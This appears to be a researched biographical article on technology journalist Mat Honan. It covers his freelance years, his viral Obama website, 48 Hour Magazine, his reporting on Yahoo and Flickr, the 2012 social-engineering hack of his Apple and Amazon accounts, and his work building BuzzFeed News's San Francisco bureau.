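# Mat Honan: a career in technology journalism

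## Early reporting, a viral website and a magazine made in 48 hours

Mat Honan is an American journalist who writes about technology and the companies that sell it. He got his first journalism job in the 1990s and later freelanced from San Francisco. By early 2008 he was also a contributing editor at Wired, a title for regular outside writers who are usually not on staff. He joined the gadget blog Gizmodo in 2011, and Wired hired him as a senior writer in July 2012. Weeks later, hackers broke into his accounts and erased his devices, an attack he reported for the magazine. BuzzFeed made him its Silicon Valley bureau chief in December 2014, as Roush reported in *BuzzFeed hires Wired's Honan to run its Silicon Valley bureau* (2014). According to his official MIT Technology Review biography, he launched BuzzFeed News's technology desk and became an executive editor. He started as editor in chief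 of MIT Technology Review on 17 August 2021, the date Roush gave in *MIT Tech Review hires Honan as editor in chief* (2021), and still held the post in October 2026.

### First job and freelance work

The start of Honan's career is the least clear part of it. In August 2012 Eric Umansky, a senior editor at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, had Honan on its podcast, and Honan called Umansky his first editor. Umansky replied that he had hired Honan "in 1990 something", according to ProPublica's transcript. Neither man named the publication or the job. The publication was probably Mother Jones, a magazine of investigative reporting. Umansky went there as a fellow after graduating in 1995 and was an editor from 1996 to 1999, according to Hunter College's *Faculty Spotlight*, and Honan later named the magazine among his outlets. But Umansky also worked at Brill's Content, a magazine about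 the media, at a date the college's profile omits, so Mother Jones remains an inference.

Salon's author page, *Mathew Honan*, describes him as a San Francisco freelancer with work in Mother Jones, Macworld and the National Journal's Technology Daily. His Salon headlines include a question about who took the computers of Indymedia, a network of activist news sites, and advice not to fear Gmail. Penguin Random House's author note, *Mathew Honan*, also lists Popular Science, The New York Sun and a contributing editorship at Wired.

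Accounts differ on whether Honan was on Wired's staff in those years. Matador Network, which interviewed him around the time he moved to Gizmodo, presented the move as a switch from one job to another, and Honan himself spoke of "working at WIRED" before it. But *The challenge*, a May 2010 Los Angeles Times post by Kellogg, called him a freelance writer, and Wired's July 2012 hiring notice, *Wired Welcomes Mat Honan* (Phillips, 2012), gives his earlier title there as contributing editor. The employer's notice is better evidence than an interviewer's introduction, and Adweek's *Wired Adds Jessi Hempel, Promotes Mat Honan* also counts his time at the magazine from 2012. Honan probably worked for Wired regularly, and perhaps in its office, without being an employee until then.

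Honan's best-documented article from his years as a contributor is "I Am Here", a Wired cover story from January 2009. Apple had opened its App Store the previous summer, and apps that tracked a phone's location were new. Honan installed every interesting one he could find on his iPhone and used them as often as possible for three weeks, as Bylin recounted in *The GPS Revolution and the Digital Music Fan*. The article won Stanford University's award for the year's best innovation journalism story, according to Phillips.

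### Barack Obama Is Your New Bicycle

By then Honan had reached a much larger audience with a joke website. On 13 February 2008, during the Democratic primaries, he put up barackobamaisyournewbicycle.com, a page that showed one of about 40 phrases in purple capitals. A click brought up another, such as one saying that Obama had fixed the visitor's car or built the visitor a robot. The title was a private joke with his wife, a keen cyclist who had started talking about the Obama campaign as much as she used to talk about bicycles. Two weeks later, Honan told MacLaughlin for the Boston Phoenix article *Obama bicycle cycle* (2008) that the site had passed 2.3 million page views and that he "would've been surprised if 200 people looked at it."

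Part of the site's appeal may have been that its intent was unclear. Honan said most visitors took it for a supporter's site, but many read it as mockery of Obama's admirers, and he had meant neither. He supported Obama and wanted to tease people about how passionate they had become, but mostly he wanted to make a toy.

Blogs at the New York Times, Time and the Economist linked to the site within weeks. Imitators followed, and by March Gordon had listed half a dozen in *The 2008 Election Is Your New Bicycle* (2008). On one, Hillary Clinton hated the radio programme This American Life; on another, George Bush had waterboarded your cat. Honan expected everyone to be sick of the joke in a week or two, but he soon had a book deal. That August, Dash recommended the book in *Me and Your Bicycle* (2008), while complaining about the "unfunny ripoffs" the site had inspired. Penguin published the book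 with the subtitle "366 Ways He Really Cares", expanding the site's 40 phrases to 366. The entries kept to the same small domestic scale. In the publisher's description of Honan's *Barack Obama is Your New Bicycle*, the senator checks under the bed for monsters and leaves a comment on your blog.

The book version could also be read in two ways. A reviewer at Brothers Judd gave it an A+ but insisted that it was really an attack, whatever its author had intended. In 2024, somebody built a version of the site for the vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz. Jason Kottke, who runs the weblog kottke.org, mentioned it in one of his *posts about Mat Honan* and credited the original site with inspiring his term "single serving sites", for websites that do only one thing.

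### 48 Hour Magazine

The next side project needed far more people. Honan traced it to a conversation in a bar with Alexis Madrigal, a staff writer at Wired.com, and Sarah Rich, a former editor at the design magazine Dwell. At Wired's office, he and Madrigal had seen a copy of Strange Light, a magazine that an Australian had put together from photographs of a dust storm within about a week of the storm. It came from a print-on-demand service, which prints a copy only when somebody orders one. This removed the usual obstacle to starting a magazine, which is paying a printer before anyone has bought a copy. Honan, Madrigal and Rich all had jobs, so they decided to make their magazine in a weekend.

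At noon Pacific time on Friday 7 May 2010, they announced a theme, "hustle", and asked people online for articles, photographs and drawings. Honan later said the rule allowed 24 hours for submissions and another 24 for choosing, editing, fact-checking and layout. But Kellogg's post that Friday set the submission deadline at 4 p.m. on Saturday, which would have left the editors only 20 hours. The finished pages were due at MagCloud, Hewlett-Packard's print-on-demand service, at noon on Sunday.

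The team worked in the offices of Mother Jones and made a 60-page issue from 1,502 submissions, paying contributors roughly the price of a beer. NewPages' *Issue Zero* names six editors: the three from the bar, the software designer Dylan Fareed, and Heather Champ and Derek Powazek, who had founded the photography magazine JPG. In later interviews Honan counted three co-founders who made decisions by committee, and supposed that this made them all editors in chief. The volunteers included established journalists. Honan recalled noticing, partway through, that Clara Jeffery, co-editor of Mother Jones, was editing a piece by the magazine writer Evan Ratliff, and that both had just received National Magazine Award nominations.

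After the second issue, Madrigal told the Columbia Journalism Review what had gone badly, in an interview published as Kirchner's *Q & A* (2010). The team had asked one person to design 60 pages in a day. About 1,000 of the first 1,502 submissions were fiction or poetry, and the editors threw most of them out at once. Madrigal had thought the live video of the editing would be central, but it just showed people reading. For the second issue the team brought in more designers and discouraged fiction and poetry. Submissions fell to about 500, but more of them were usable.

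A copy of the magazine cost $10. Honan believed MagCloud charged 20 cents a page, but 60 pages at that rate would cost $12, more than the cover price, so he must have had the rate or the page count slightly wrong. He was still right that print on demand removes both the initial outlay and the economies of scale. As Madrigal put it, the thousandth copy costs as much as the first, and there is no cheap pile of extras to give away. The first issue had sold over 1,000 copies by 20 May, according to PetaPixel's *48 Hour Magazine Hit with a Cease and Desist Letter from CBS* (2010), and eventually sold more than 2,500, according to Romenesko's *Longshot team starts work on No. 3 this afternoon*.

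### CBS and the new name

Sales of that issue stopped because of its title. On 11 May, two days after the deadline, a lawyer at CBS wrote to the team alleging that the title infringed the trademark of the network's long-running news programme *48 Hours*. The editors had neither checked the name nor formed a company. Their note to readers had said that "it doesn't take a bunch of money and lawyers to make something great", a line the ABA Journal repeated. Honan told the New York Times that none of them had known the programme was still on the air. A former CBS News executive replied in HuffPost, "Ever heard of Google?", and disclosed that he was married to the programme's executive producer.

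CBS's trademark claim depended on whether buyers were likely to confuse the two products. A former lawyer writing in Mediaite's *48 Hours* thought the claim weak because one was a television show and the other a magazine, though he admitted to having refreshed his knowledge of trademark law on Wikipedia. Techdirt's *48 Hours (TV Show) Gets Upset At 48 HR (Magazine)* (2010) disagreed, arguing that both were journalism and that confusion was plausible. No court decided the question. The team hired a lawyer, chose not to fight and agreed to change the name, but objected when CBS asked for the web address and a right to vet the replacement. "I don't feel like they're negotiating, I feel like they're demanding," Honan said, in remarks that Adweek's *That CBS vs 48 HR Magazine Dispute Continues* quoted from Business Insider. The sides settled about two months after the letter. The magazine became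 Longshot and gave up the address, and CBS agreed to redirect visitors to the new site until the end of the year, Adweek reported.

The team produced the second issue, on the theme "comeback", in the Los Angeles office of GOOD magazine over the last weekend of August 2010. Kirchner's *Longshot Wants Your Stories (Right Away)* (2010) relayed the call for work, which invited anything from 140 characters to 4,000 words, including ships' logs and woodcuts. The team won a Knight-Batten Award for Innovations in Journalism for the two 2010 issues. In 2011, the founders sought $7,500 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter to cover all the costs of a third issue and give contributors more than a drink as payment.

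### The case for print

Honan told the New York Times that the appeal of making a print magazine, for people who earned their living online, was the "thingness" of the result. Before the third issue, he told Matador Network that print offers a focused kind of reading that the web does not, and that a magazine made in a weekend is also a record of that weekend, something to keep on a shelf. He thought the tight limits helped because a theme and a deadline give people something to push against. Madrigal argued that print gives editors more control because they decide what surrounds each piece, whereas an online reader may arrive from Reddit or a hostile blog with expectations the editor never sees.

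Honan expected print circulations to keep falling, with general-interest titles suffering most and smaller magazines surviving much as printed books have. Longshot fits that forecast but is poor evidence for it, since it relied on donated offices and nearly free labour, and Madrigal conceded that it did not "drive huge sales". Honan said the magazine could not have existed ten years earlier, because it needed Twitter to find contributors and Google Docs to edit their work. He also learned more about marketing than he had expected, chiefly that the surest way to get attention for something on a crowded internet is to let people help make it. The plan for the third issue included an edition for tablets and phones, which he warned might fail.

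### Gizmodo

Honan had just joined Gizmodo, then run from New York, as a senior reporter when he gave that interview. When Apple announced the iPhone 4S that October, he wrote that he had hoped for something "bold and interesting looking". He defended caring about looks, arguing that if nobody did, everyone would carry a thick brick with a 12-day battery. In January 2012 he published "Fever Dream of a Guilt-Ridden Gadget Reporter". The show notes for a later Longform interview list it alongside his Wired work.

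His most substantial Gizmodo article appeared on 15 May 2012, and Boing Boing (2012) recommended it the same day. *How Yahoo Killed Flickr and Lost the Internet* tries to explain how Flickr, the leading photo-sharing site when Yahoo bought it in 2005, had become a backwater seven years later. Honan starts with how such deals are structured. The buyer often pays part of the price at first and the rest as the smaller company meets targets set by the buyer's corporate development department. Those targets are mostly about integrating the new product with the buyer's existing ones, so both sides have a financial reason to put integration ahead of new features. Honan reports that Yahoo also charged the cost of the integration work to Flickr's own budget and allocated resources according to profit. "The money goes to the cash cows, not the cash calf," a former member of the team told him. Flickr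 earned less than Yahoo Mail, so it got fewer resources, built less and attracted fewer new users.

He traces this through two failures, the first in social networking. Flickr already let people sort their contacts into friends and family and decide who saw what when Facebook members could upload only a profile picture. But Yahoo was preoccupied with catching Google in search. An unnamed Yahoo executive told Honan that the company had bought Flickr for its index of tagged, searchable photographs and did not care about the community that tagged them. In 2007 Yahoo made every Flickr member log in with a Yahoo account, which infuriated the early users.

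Flickr's second failure was on mobile. A separate Yahoo division controlled all the company's mobile apps, and Flickr's staff could not release their own. Apple's App Store opened in July 2008, but the official Flickr app didn't arrive until September 2009. It shrank people's pictures, made them upload one at a time and didn't let new users sign up. Instagram came out a little over a year later.

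Honan's account of how Yahoo damaged Flickr is persuasive, though some of his own interviews complicate the headline's claim that Yahoo killed it. Flickr's co-founder Caterina Fake told him that Yahoo had been "a great steward" and that the site thrived for two years after the sale. A former engineer put some of the blame on Flickr's staff, who looked down on Facebook and did not want to work hard enough to rebuild the product. Several of the harshest sources are anonymous, but Heather Champ, Flickr's former head of community, is named. She says she knew she could not stay after a Yahoo vice president walked out halfway through her team's presentation. The article does not mention that she and Honan had edited 48 Hour Magazine together two years before. Honan bases his claim that Flickr had emptied out partly on how few of his own friends still posted there, which he says is anecdotal.

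Bryan Pendleton, a blogger who read the piece the day it came out, found some of the usual griping and revisionist history about Yahoo in it, but also "genuine insights". He took the title of his post, *Unwieldy companies overrun with vice presidents* (2012), from one of Honan's sentences. Gizmodo reran the article when Yahoo bought the blogging service Tumblr for $1.1 billion, as a reminder of what Honan said in *Flashback* had happened to an earlier purchase. Honan had long since left for Wired by then.

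## The 2012 hack and the years as senior writer at Wired

Honan had been a senior writer at Wired for only a few weeks when, on Friday 3 August 2012, hackers took over his Apple, Google and Twitter accounts and erased his phone, tablet and laptop. They wanted his Twitter name, @mat. He had joined Twitter in its first months, when first names were still available, and by 2012 some hackers collected short names as trophies. He told the story the following Monday in *How Apple and Amazon Security Flaws Led to My Epic Hacking* (2012). The attackers had used social engineering, tricking support-line staff at Amazon and Apple into giving them access, and had not broken any code or guessed any password.

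### How the attackers got in

The attackers worked backwards from Honan's Twitter account. His profile linked to his personal website, which gave his Gmail address, and they guessed that he also used that address for Twitter. If so, they could reset his Twitter password through Gmail. Google's account recovery page showed them his backup address with most of the letters hidden. It was plainly an address at me.com, Apple's e-mail service, and Honan used the same name before the @ sign on several accounts, so they could guess the rest. A new password for his Apple account would therefore get them into Gmail, and then into Twitter.

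Apple's support staff would issue a temporary password to a caller who knew a customer's billing address and the last four digits of a card on file. The attackers found Honan's address in the public registration record for his website and got the digits through two phone calls to Amazon. On the first, the caller posed as Honan and added a new credit card to his account. Amazon asked only for a name, an e-mail address and a billing address. On the second, he said he had lost access to the account and gave the new card's number to verify his identity. Amazon then let him add another e-mail address, which he used to reset the password. Once logged in, he could see the last four digits of every card Honan had stored.

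Amazon displayed those digits because it didn't treat them as secret, while Apple accepted them as proof of identity. Honan blamed this mismatch, which explains how the attack passed from one company to the other. But each procedure was also weak by itself. Amazon let callers prove their identity with a number they had supplied on the previous call. Anyone who took card payments by phone, such as the 16-year-old at Pizza Hut in Honan's example, already had what Apple asked for.

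He pieced together the timing from Apple's support records and his own e-mail:

| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4:33 p.m. | A caller posing as Honan tells Apple he can't get into his me.com e-mail. He fails the security questions, but Apple issues a temporary password anyway. |
| 4:50 | Apple's reset confirmation reaches the me.com inbox. The attackers move it to the trash and use its link to set their own password. |
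| 4:52 | Google's password recovery e-mail arrives in the same inbox. Two minutes later, another confirms that the password has changed. |
| 5:00 | The attackers wipe the iPhone. |
| 5:01 | They wipe the iPad. |
| 5:02 | They reset the Twitter password. |
| 5:05 | They wipe the MacBook. Around this time they also delete the Google account. |
| 5:10 | Honan calls Apple. |
| 5:12 | The attackers take credit for the hack in a post from @mat. |

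Honan was playing with his daughter when his phone shut down, and he assumed it was a software fault. Then his laptop screen went grey and asked for a PIN he had never set. He spent an hour and a half on the phone to Apple, much of it wasted because the representative had misheard his name and was looking at a Mr Herman's account. Nobody at Apple mentioned the 4:33 call until he asked about it.

The attackers had erased the devices with Apple's Find My service, which lets the owner of a stolen phone or computer wipe it remotely. Whoever ordered a wipe of a Mac also chose the PIN that could stop it, so Honan could not intervene. He thought Apple should have required a second form of proof when an owner first switched the service on. He told ProPublica that within days he had heard from someone whose ex-husband had used the same feature against them.

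The attackers' only reason for wiping the devices was to stop Honan from getting his Twitter account back. He lost eight years of Gmail messages and, because he hadn't backed up his laptop, all his photographs from the first year and a half of his daughter's life. Some showed her with great-grandparents who had since died. He told NPR (2012) that by 9 August he had recovered his Google account but none of the data from the laptop. The recovery company DriveSavers later retrieved data from it, with considerable effort and money, according to Sean (2012) in *Cosmo The Hacker God*, a post on the security company F-Secure's blog.

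Honan also blamed himself for not having turned on two-factor authentication for Gmail. This requires a second proof of identity besides the password, usually a code that the service sends to the user's phone. In the article he wrote that it would have stopped the attack at Google's recovery page, which wouldn't have shown his backup address. Two days later he told ProPublica that it would have protected his Google account but done nothing for him with Apple. The two statements are compatible, because two-factor authentication would have blocked the route these attackers took, but anyone who learned his me.com address some other way could still have called Apple and wiped his devices.

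### The bargain with Phobia

That night Honan set up a second Twitter account and posted his theory that somebody had cracked his seven-character Apple password by trying every combination. One of the attackers, who called himself Phobia, sent him a message. The exchange began with taunts and moved from Twitter to e-mail and then to instant messaging. Phobia knew some of Honan's passwords and other details, which convinced Honan that Phobia had taken part.

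Phobia asked whether he would get into trouble for talking. Honan promised not to press charges if Phobia explained how the attack worked, and he told ProPublica that he decided then to write about it. On 8 August someone from the California Attorney General's office contacted Honan, and he declined to press charges.

Umansky, who had been Honan's first editor, likened this to a reporter's promise of anonymity, and Honan said that was exactly what he had tried to offer. The comparison is only partly right, because a reporter who grants anonymity withholds a name, and Honan didn't have Phobia's name at the time. He instead gave up his own complaint as the victim of a crime. He couldn't give up anyone else's, and the attackers had also posted racist messages from Gizmodo's Twitter account, which was still linked to his from his time there. He had also heard from at least one other person the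 same group had targeted. He couldn't promise immunity either, since American prosecutors can bring charges without a victim's consent, though an unwilling victim makes their job harder.

In return Honan got something he could check. On Monday 6 August Wired's staff tried the Apple method on a different account, and it worked. They also repeated the Amazon trick twice within minutes, using a fake card number from a website that generates them. His colleagues Roberto Baldwin and Christina Bonnington contributed reporting. Apple said its staff had not completely followed its internal policies in Honan's case, but its support line had told him twice that the billing address and card digits were all it needed. The successful Apple test favours Honan's version. Even if Apple had a stricter policy, its staff had now failed to follow it for at least two accounts.

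Phobia's claims about himself are much weaker evidence. He said that he was 19, that he hadn't known Honan was a journalist, that a partner had wiped the laptop, and that he wanted to expose security flaws so that companies would fix them. Honan suspected he was younger and couldn't tell whether there were two attackers or ten. In Mozilla's 2018 podcast *Your Password Is the Worst*, Honan described a more ordinary motive. He said the attackers were teenagers who knew another Mat and hoped to sell him the name or trade it for something. He also said he had worked out who they were but had never named them.

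The bargain was probably worth making. It brought Phobia new notoriety, as Honan admitted, but it also gave Wired a working description of a flaw that threatened anyone with an Apple account, when neither company had warned its customers.

### Repairs, and who should make them

Amazon told Prince (2012), in *Apple, Amazon Change Security Policies After Hack of Journalist's Accounts*, that it had changed its procedures on 6 August, the same Monday that Wired was testing them. It stopped letting customers change settings such as credit cards and e-mail addresses by phone, according to MacStories' *Amazon And Apple Take Steps To Fix Security Holes*. Apple then suspended phone resets. When a Wired reporter tried another one, the representative said the system no longer allowed it and that he didn't know why. Honan and Nathan Olivarez-Giles reported the suspension for Wired, and Apple confirmed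 it. Customers would have to use Apple's website for now, and the company promised to require stronger proof of identity when phone resets resumed.

Silicon Republic's *Amazon and Apple make security changes following hack attack on Wired reporter* called the measures a quick fix. The measures closed the route the attackers had used, and Wired's reporters could no longer get through. But they did not fix the wider problem that each company decided for itself what counted as proof of identity, without knowing what information other companies gave away.

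Websites, including Wired, published advice on how to avoid becoming the next Mat Honan. Honan thought most of this advice was aimed at the wrong people. "The onus ought to be on the corporations that we trust our data to," he told ProPublica, adding that the protection had to be reasonably convenient. An American government security official had told him the year before that people abandon security measures that are hard to use. He worried that readers who had just turned on two-factor authentication would give up on it a month later, when Google asked them for another code.

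This differs a little from his article, in which he wrote that he was mostly angry with himself, because he was assigning blame for two different things. He could have saved his photographs by backing them up, but no customer could have changed what Apple's staff accepted over the phone. By 2018 he placed more responsibility on users. He compared good security to herd immunity, because a scammer who takes over one person's account can use it to ask that person's friends for money.

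### "Kill the Password"

Honan spent the autumn studying how other people's accounts could be broken into, and in November he published the results online as "Kill the Password", Wired's cover story for December 2012. His own passwords had been good, with seven characters for Apple, ten for Twitter and 19 for Gmail. He argued that passwords could no longer be fixed. Cracking software could make guesses in bulk, and it already tried common substitutions such as "p4ssw0rd", as The Week's *Why it's time to kill the online password* summarised. People would forget any password long enough to be safe, so companies had to let them back in, often using facts that anybody could look up.

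His examples were mostly of this last kind. In a passage quoted by SmartCompany, he wrote that an intruder might need only a customer's name and city of birth to reset an AOL password, and could then search the mailbox for the word "bank" and repeat the process on the bank's site. David Pogue, a technology columnist at the New York Times, had chosen security questions about his first car and his favourite model of car, and had answered both in print. His third question asked where he had been on 1 January 2000, and the hackers correctly guessed "party". The head of the web company CloudFlare had two-factor authentication, but his attackers used his Social Security number to get AT&T to forward his calls, so they received Google's automated call with the code.

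Honan concluded that access to accounts could no longer depend on secrets. People recognise a friend in the street without asking for identification, he argued, because a familiar jacket, voice and location together are convincing. He thought an important account should likewise combine many signals, perhaps including the user's whereabouts, habits, speech and even DNA. He admitted that this meant letting companies track people and that it "sounds creepy", but he believed the alternative was chaos and theft.

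The software developer Michael Tsai (2012), in a post also called *Kill the Password*, argued that Honan had blamed the wrong thing and that the real problem was how easily an outsider could reset a password. He added an example from another developer, Daniel Jalkut, who had failed to break into his own AOL account and let Honan, a friend, try. Within hours Honan sent Jalkut a picture of the page for choosing a new password. Honan had needed only Jalkut's home town and an e-mail address.

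On this point, Honan's own case supports Tsai's diagnosis over the cover story's headline. *Apple and Amazon Security Flaws Led to Mat Honan’s Hacking* (2012) had pointed out in August that the attack would have worked just as well against a long random password. Honan could answer that any password system needs resets because people forget their passwords, but whatever replaces passwords will also need a way to restore access, because people lose phones and injure their fingers. A caller with a convincing story may again be able to talk a support worker into granting that access.

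In *Regrettably @Mat Honan is Entirely Wrong about “Killing Passwords” /cc @Wired*, the security specialist Alec Muffett praised the practical advice in Honan's article but objected to its main proposal, replacing passwords, which he thought came from fear. He suggested that websites could refuse guessable passwords and store the rest in a form that is slow to crack, and that users could let password-management software remember them. Most of all, he wanted people to remain able to use a different name and password on every site, with no company in the middle, so that losing one need not endanger the others. Honan's system would tie every account to one real, closely tracked identity.

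Muffett's practical measures wouldn't have helped Honan in August, when nobody cracked or guessed a password. His principle fits the case better, because the attackers used one account to reach the next, and a system that linked all of them to a single identity might make that worse. Honan seems to have moved somewhat towards this view. In 2018 he still told Mozilla that passwords were "fundamentally flawed", but he didn't want to pay for things with his face, and he thought a national identity database would alarm most people.

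Passkeys, which replace a typed password with a cryptographic key on the user's device, have spread widely but have not displaced passwords. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that promotes passkeys, estimates that 5 billion are in use. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 43% of security professionals in a survey by two login companies still used passwords to log in to work. Each site gets a different passkey, so passkeys keep the separation Muffett valued and don't need the tracking Honan expected.

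### Cosmo and the Facebook experiment

Between the hack and the cover story, Honan met another young hacker in person. His September 2012 profile of "Cosmo", a 15-year-old who had left high school, describes how the boy got into accounts at Amazon, Apple, AOL, PayPal and AT&T. According to the extract Longreads published, the PayPal method also used the last four digits of a payment method, which Cosmo could get from Amazon. He then added a bank account opened under an invented identity. Wired again tested its source's claims and found that a person could open an online bank account with computer-generated details, but the bank also required a driving licence number, which the reporters had to get from a second website. The profile strengthens Honan's case against the companies because it shows the same weakness at firms that had played no part in his hack.

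In August 2014 Honan tested how Facebook's news feed would respond to somebody who liked everything. The site's software chooses which posts to show each user partly from what that user has "liked". For 48 hours he clicked "like" on whatever Facebook showed him, including things he hated, and added more than a thousand likes to his profile, Gizmodo's *Here’s What Happens If You Like Everything On Your Facebook Feed* reported.

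The feed changed quickly. He liked a post his cousin had shared from the politician Joe Kennedy, and Facebook suggested more Kennedys, a Clinton and a Shriver. He also liked Amazon, a coupon site and the department store Kohl's. After about an hour there were no people left in his feed, he wrote in a passage quoted in The Dish's *What Happens When You Like Absolutely Everything* (2014). Nearly all the posts came from Upworthy and the Huffington Post, which specialised in widely shared stories.

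Honan's two days of liking everything on Facebook showed how fast the software could react, and that a user who did this would soon see publishers and brands in place of friends. The feeds on his phone and his computer were also quite different from each other. In a line that Motherboard highlighted, he wrote that they eventually became "deeply stupid". But one man's account over two days can't show how much an ordinary user's occasional likes matter, and hardly anybody uses Facebook as he did.

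## Building the San Francisco bureau of BuzzFeed News

Honan left Wired for BuzzFeed, which was best known for lists, quizzes and cat videos. It had started original reporting only three years earlier, when it hired Ben Smith from Politico as editor in chief. By about 2014 Smith had hired more than 150 reporters and editors, and the site had 130 million visitors a month, according to Nieman Reports' *Rewriting J-School*. In August 2014 BuzzFeed raised $50 million at a valuation of $850 million and gave news its own category on the homepage, according to Nieman Lab's *A history of BuzzFeed News, Part I* (2023).

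Business Insider called technology a niche BuzzFeed had struggled with and said the new office was meant to make the site a must-read for technology news. BuzzFeed already covered the subject. In the oral history of the newsroom that Notopoulos (2023) compiled with Ellie Hall, technology is one of a handful of news sections in 2012, and John Herrman appears as a former technology editor. The claim in Honan's official biography that he launched the technology desk therefore probably refers to the one he built in San Francisco.

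Smith announced the appointment on 3 December 2014. He said technology was "no longer a niche beat" because it was behind the biggest cultural and economic changes in the world, and he praised Honan for always understanding this. Roush reported that the office would be BuzzFeed's eighth bureau. Honan promised coverage that would be "aggressive and bold, like our hiring".

### The plan

Honan described his plans to Capital New York the following March, in an interview excerpted in *How BuzzFeed plans to cover the tech industry* (Roush, 2015). First he wanted to hire good people "from all walks of life" and leave them to do their best work. They would write without jargon for a general audience, but they wouldn't explain every term to readers who had arrived from a phone or a social network. He didn't want to sound too much like a technology blog or a newspaper.

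He also wanted to publish on social networks, and said BuzzFeed had "the luxury, to some extent," of not having to bring readers back to its own site. Publishers that depend on banner advertising need those visits, but BuzzFeed relied more on native advertising, which is paid material made to resemble a site's own posts. About 75% of its traffic came from social networks that month, and Facebook was negotiating with BuzzFeed and other publishers to host their articles directly, according to Nieman Lab. The plan suited BuzzFeed's business at the time, but it made the company more dependent on the platforms that Honan's reporters were supposed to investigate. Nothing in their later work on Facebook suggests that this made them timid.

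### Hiring the team

BuzzFeed announced its first four San Francisco hires in February 2015. John Paczkowski came from Re/code, a technology news site whose founder, Kara Swisher, had broken the news of Honan's appointment. In the same article, she noted that BuzzFeed was trying to poach her reporters and said she welcomed the challenge. William Alden came from DealBook, the New York Times's financial news section, and Caroline O'Donovan from the Nieman Journalism Lab. The fourth, Nicole Nguyen of Popsugar, worked in the office but reported to an editor at BuzzFeed Life, according to *BuzzFeed hires tech journalists for San Francisco* (Roush, 2015).

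Paczkowski got results quickly, publishing three articles about Apple between 9 and 19 March. They included reports that the company would accept rivals' phones for trade-in and was preparing a new television box. In *Paczkowski rocks*, Elmer-DeWitt (2015) wrote that Paczkowski was proving his worth, but wondered how this journalism would fit with the cruder headlines on BuzzFeed's front page.

Nitasha Tiku joined from The Verge in May. *BuzzFeed hires Tiku to cover tech news* (Roush, 2015) quotes Tiku as saying that Honan had made "a very compelling case" for the bureau. Tiku added that many people outside the industry were curious and anxious about Silicon Valley, and that Honan had been writing for them for years. His reputation as a writer evidently helped him recruit.

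Honan recalled in the oral history that BuzzFeed had "no budgetary limit on ambitious work" in those days and always approved requests for money if the story was good. Business Insider counted 17 technology reporters hired after the office opened. In April 2016 Honan hired Priya Anand, a consumer fraud and cybersecurity reporter at MarketWatch, to cover technology and transport (Roush, 2016, *BuzzFeed hires tech/transportation reporter from MarketWatch.com*).

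Honan hired Pranav Dixit in India the same year, although BuzzFeed News had no bureau there. Dixit credited him with realising that American technology companies were changing lives around the world and that the desk's coverage should reflect this. Dixit's job was to question those companies as they competed for a billion Indians coming online for the first time.

Ryan Mac joined the technology team of 20 from Forbes in June 2017, according to Poynter. Honan was bureau chief and Paczkowski was technology editor. Mac had been the first to report that the investor Peter Thiel was financing the wrestler Hulk Hogan's lawsuit against Gawker. He told Poynter that he didn't want to cover "the next app launch off of a press release" and preferred stories that took a lot of reporting.

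### The Open Lab

In a piece for BuzzFeed on 27 May 2015, Honan announced the Open Lab for Journalism, Technology and the Arts, a workshop inside the bureau. He called the media's usual experiments, with advertising and paywalls, "deeply boring" to most people. "Screw it, let's fly drones," he wrote (quoted in Hare, 2015), and he proposed fitting them with lasers. The more serious idea was to show everyone else how to build whatever the lab built. The lab released its work under open source licences, which let other people use and modify it.

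Four fellows were to stay for one year and a senior fellow for two. Amanda Hickman, formerly of the document-publishing service DocumentCloud, became the senior fellow and ran the lab with Honan. A call for the second group of applicants, BuzzFeed's *Fellowship* (2016), offered a salary of $100,000 and the use of two 3D printers. The industrial company GE and the arts organisation Eyebeam helped sponsor the first group. O'Donovan remembered the lab as "a giant glass box" where engineers made animatronic stuffed animals, and said guests at the opening party kept crashing their hoverboards into the walls.

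The stuffed animals belonged to Christine Sunu, who was studying whether internet-connected objects could convey information in softer, more lifelike forms. Other fellows' projects were closer to reporting, as BuzzFeed Open Lab's *2016 Show & Tell* (2016) describes:

- Westley Hennigh-Palermo worked on BuzzBot, an automated account on Facebook Messenger. BuzzFeed News used it at the 2016 party conventions to exchange messages with thousands of delegates, protesters and people watching at home.
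- Ben Kreimer made cheap 3D-printed rigs for shooting 360-degree video and adapted cameras to helmets and a drone. He also turned drone photographs of an excavated Roman city into a virtual one that people could walk through.
- The Saito Group, a collective, wrote a tool that gathers tweets posted within a chosen distance of a place. It also designed a digital billboard that moved across a map of San Francisco from one eviction to the next, showing a line of testimony at each.

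In the second year, Jamica El built cameras into clothes for news gathering and Caroline Sinders researched the alt-right, according to California College of the Arts' *Open Lab Review*.

In March 2017 Honan told staff that the lab would close in October, when its two-year commitment ended. In his memo, published by Poynter (2017), he wrote that "it makes more sense to have engineers and hackers integrated directly into the ...". The lab's projects partly support his argument. BuzzBot and the camera rigs were useful because reporters used them, though the plush toys didn't much need a newsroom. Cost may also have mattered, though he didn't mention it in the memo. Four fellows at $100,000 each cost $400,000 a year before benefits, less whatever the sponsors paid. The Financial Times had reported in 2016 that BuzzFeed missed its revenue target for the previous year by 32%, which the company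 denied.

### Executive editor

By August 2017, Honan's responsibilities had spread beyond technology. That month he announced that Jennifer Kingson, an editor at the New York Times, would run BuzzFeed's business desk, which would cover subjects from the decline of physical shops to changes in higher education. Roush (2017) still called him San Francisco bureau chief in *BuzzFeed hires NY Times’ Kingson to be business editor*. According to his biography at MIT Technology Review, he was an executive editor at BuzzFeed, but it doesn't date the promotion or list his duties, so it is unclear which desks reported to him. The promotion probably came between August 2017 and his departure in 2021.

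This makes it hard to judge another line of the biography, which credits "his teams" at BuzzFeed News with Polk, Livingston and Mirror awards and the 2021 Pulitzer Prize. His connection to the winners varies a good deal from prize to prize.

### Facebook in the Philippines

Davey Alba won the Livingston Award for "How Duterte Used Facebook to Fuel the Philippine Drug War", published in 2018. Rodrigo Duterte had won the Philippine presidency in 2016 after promising a violent campaign against drugs. By the time Alba reported from Manila, police and vigilantes had killed more than 12,000 people.

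Alba's article for BuzzFeed News first explains why Facebook mattered so much in the Philippines. In 2013 the company and a local phone carrier began offering Facebook without data charges, but reading a news site on a phone still used expensive data. By 2018, 69 million Filipinos had accounts, which was practically everyone with internet access. Many people who saw a false story on Facebook therefore couldn't check it elsewhere without paying for data.

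Alba interviewed both men who claimed to have directed Duterte's social media campaign. One of them, Pompee La Viña, shared a strategy document that proposed stirring up anger, hope and pride, with anger first. The other, Nic Gabunada, said the campaign had realised that supporters would spread coordinated messages because posting was free. A pro-Duterte writer with more than 650,000 followers told Alba that she and two other leading supporters used a chat group to discuss which issues to push.

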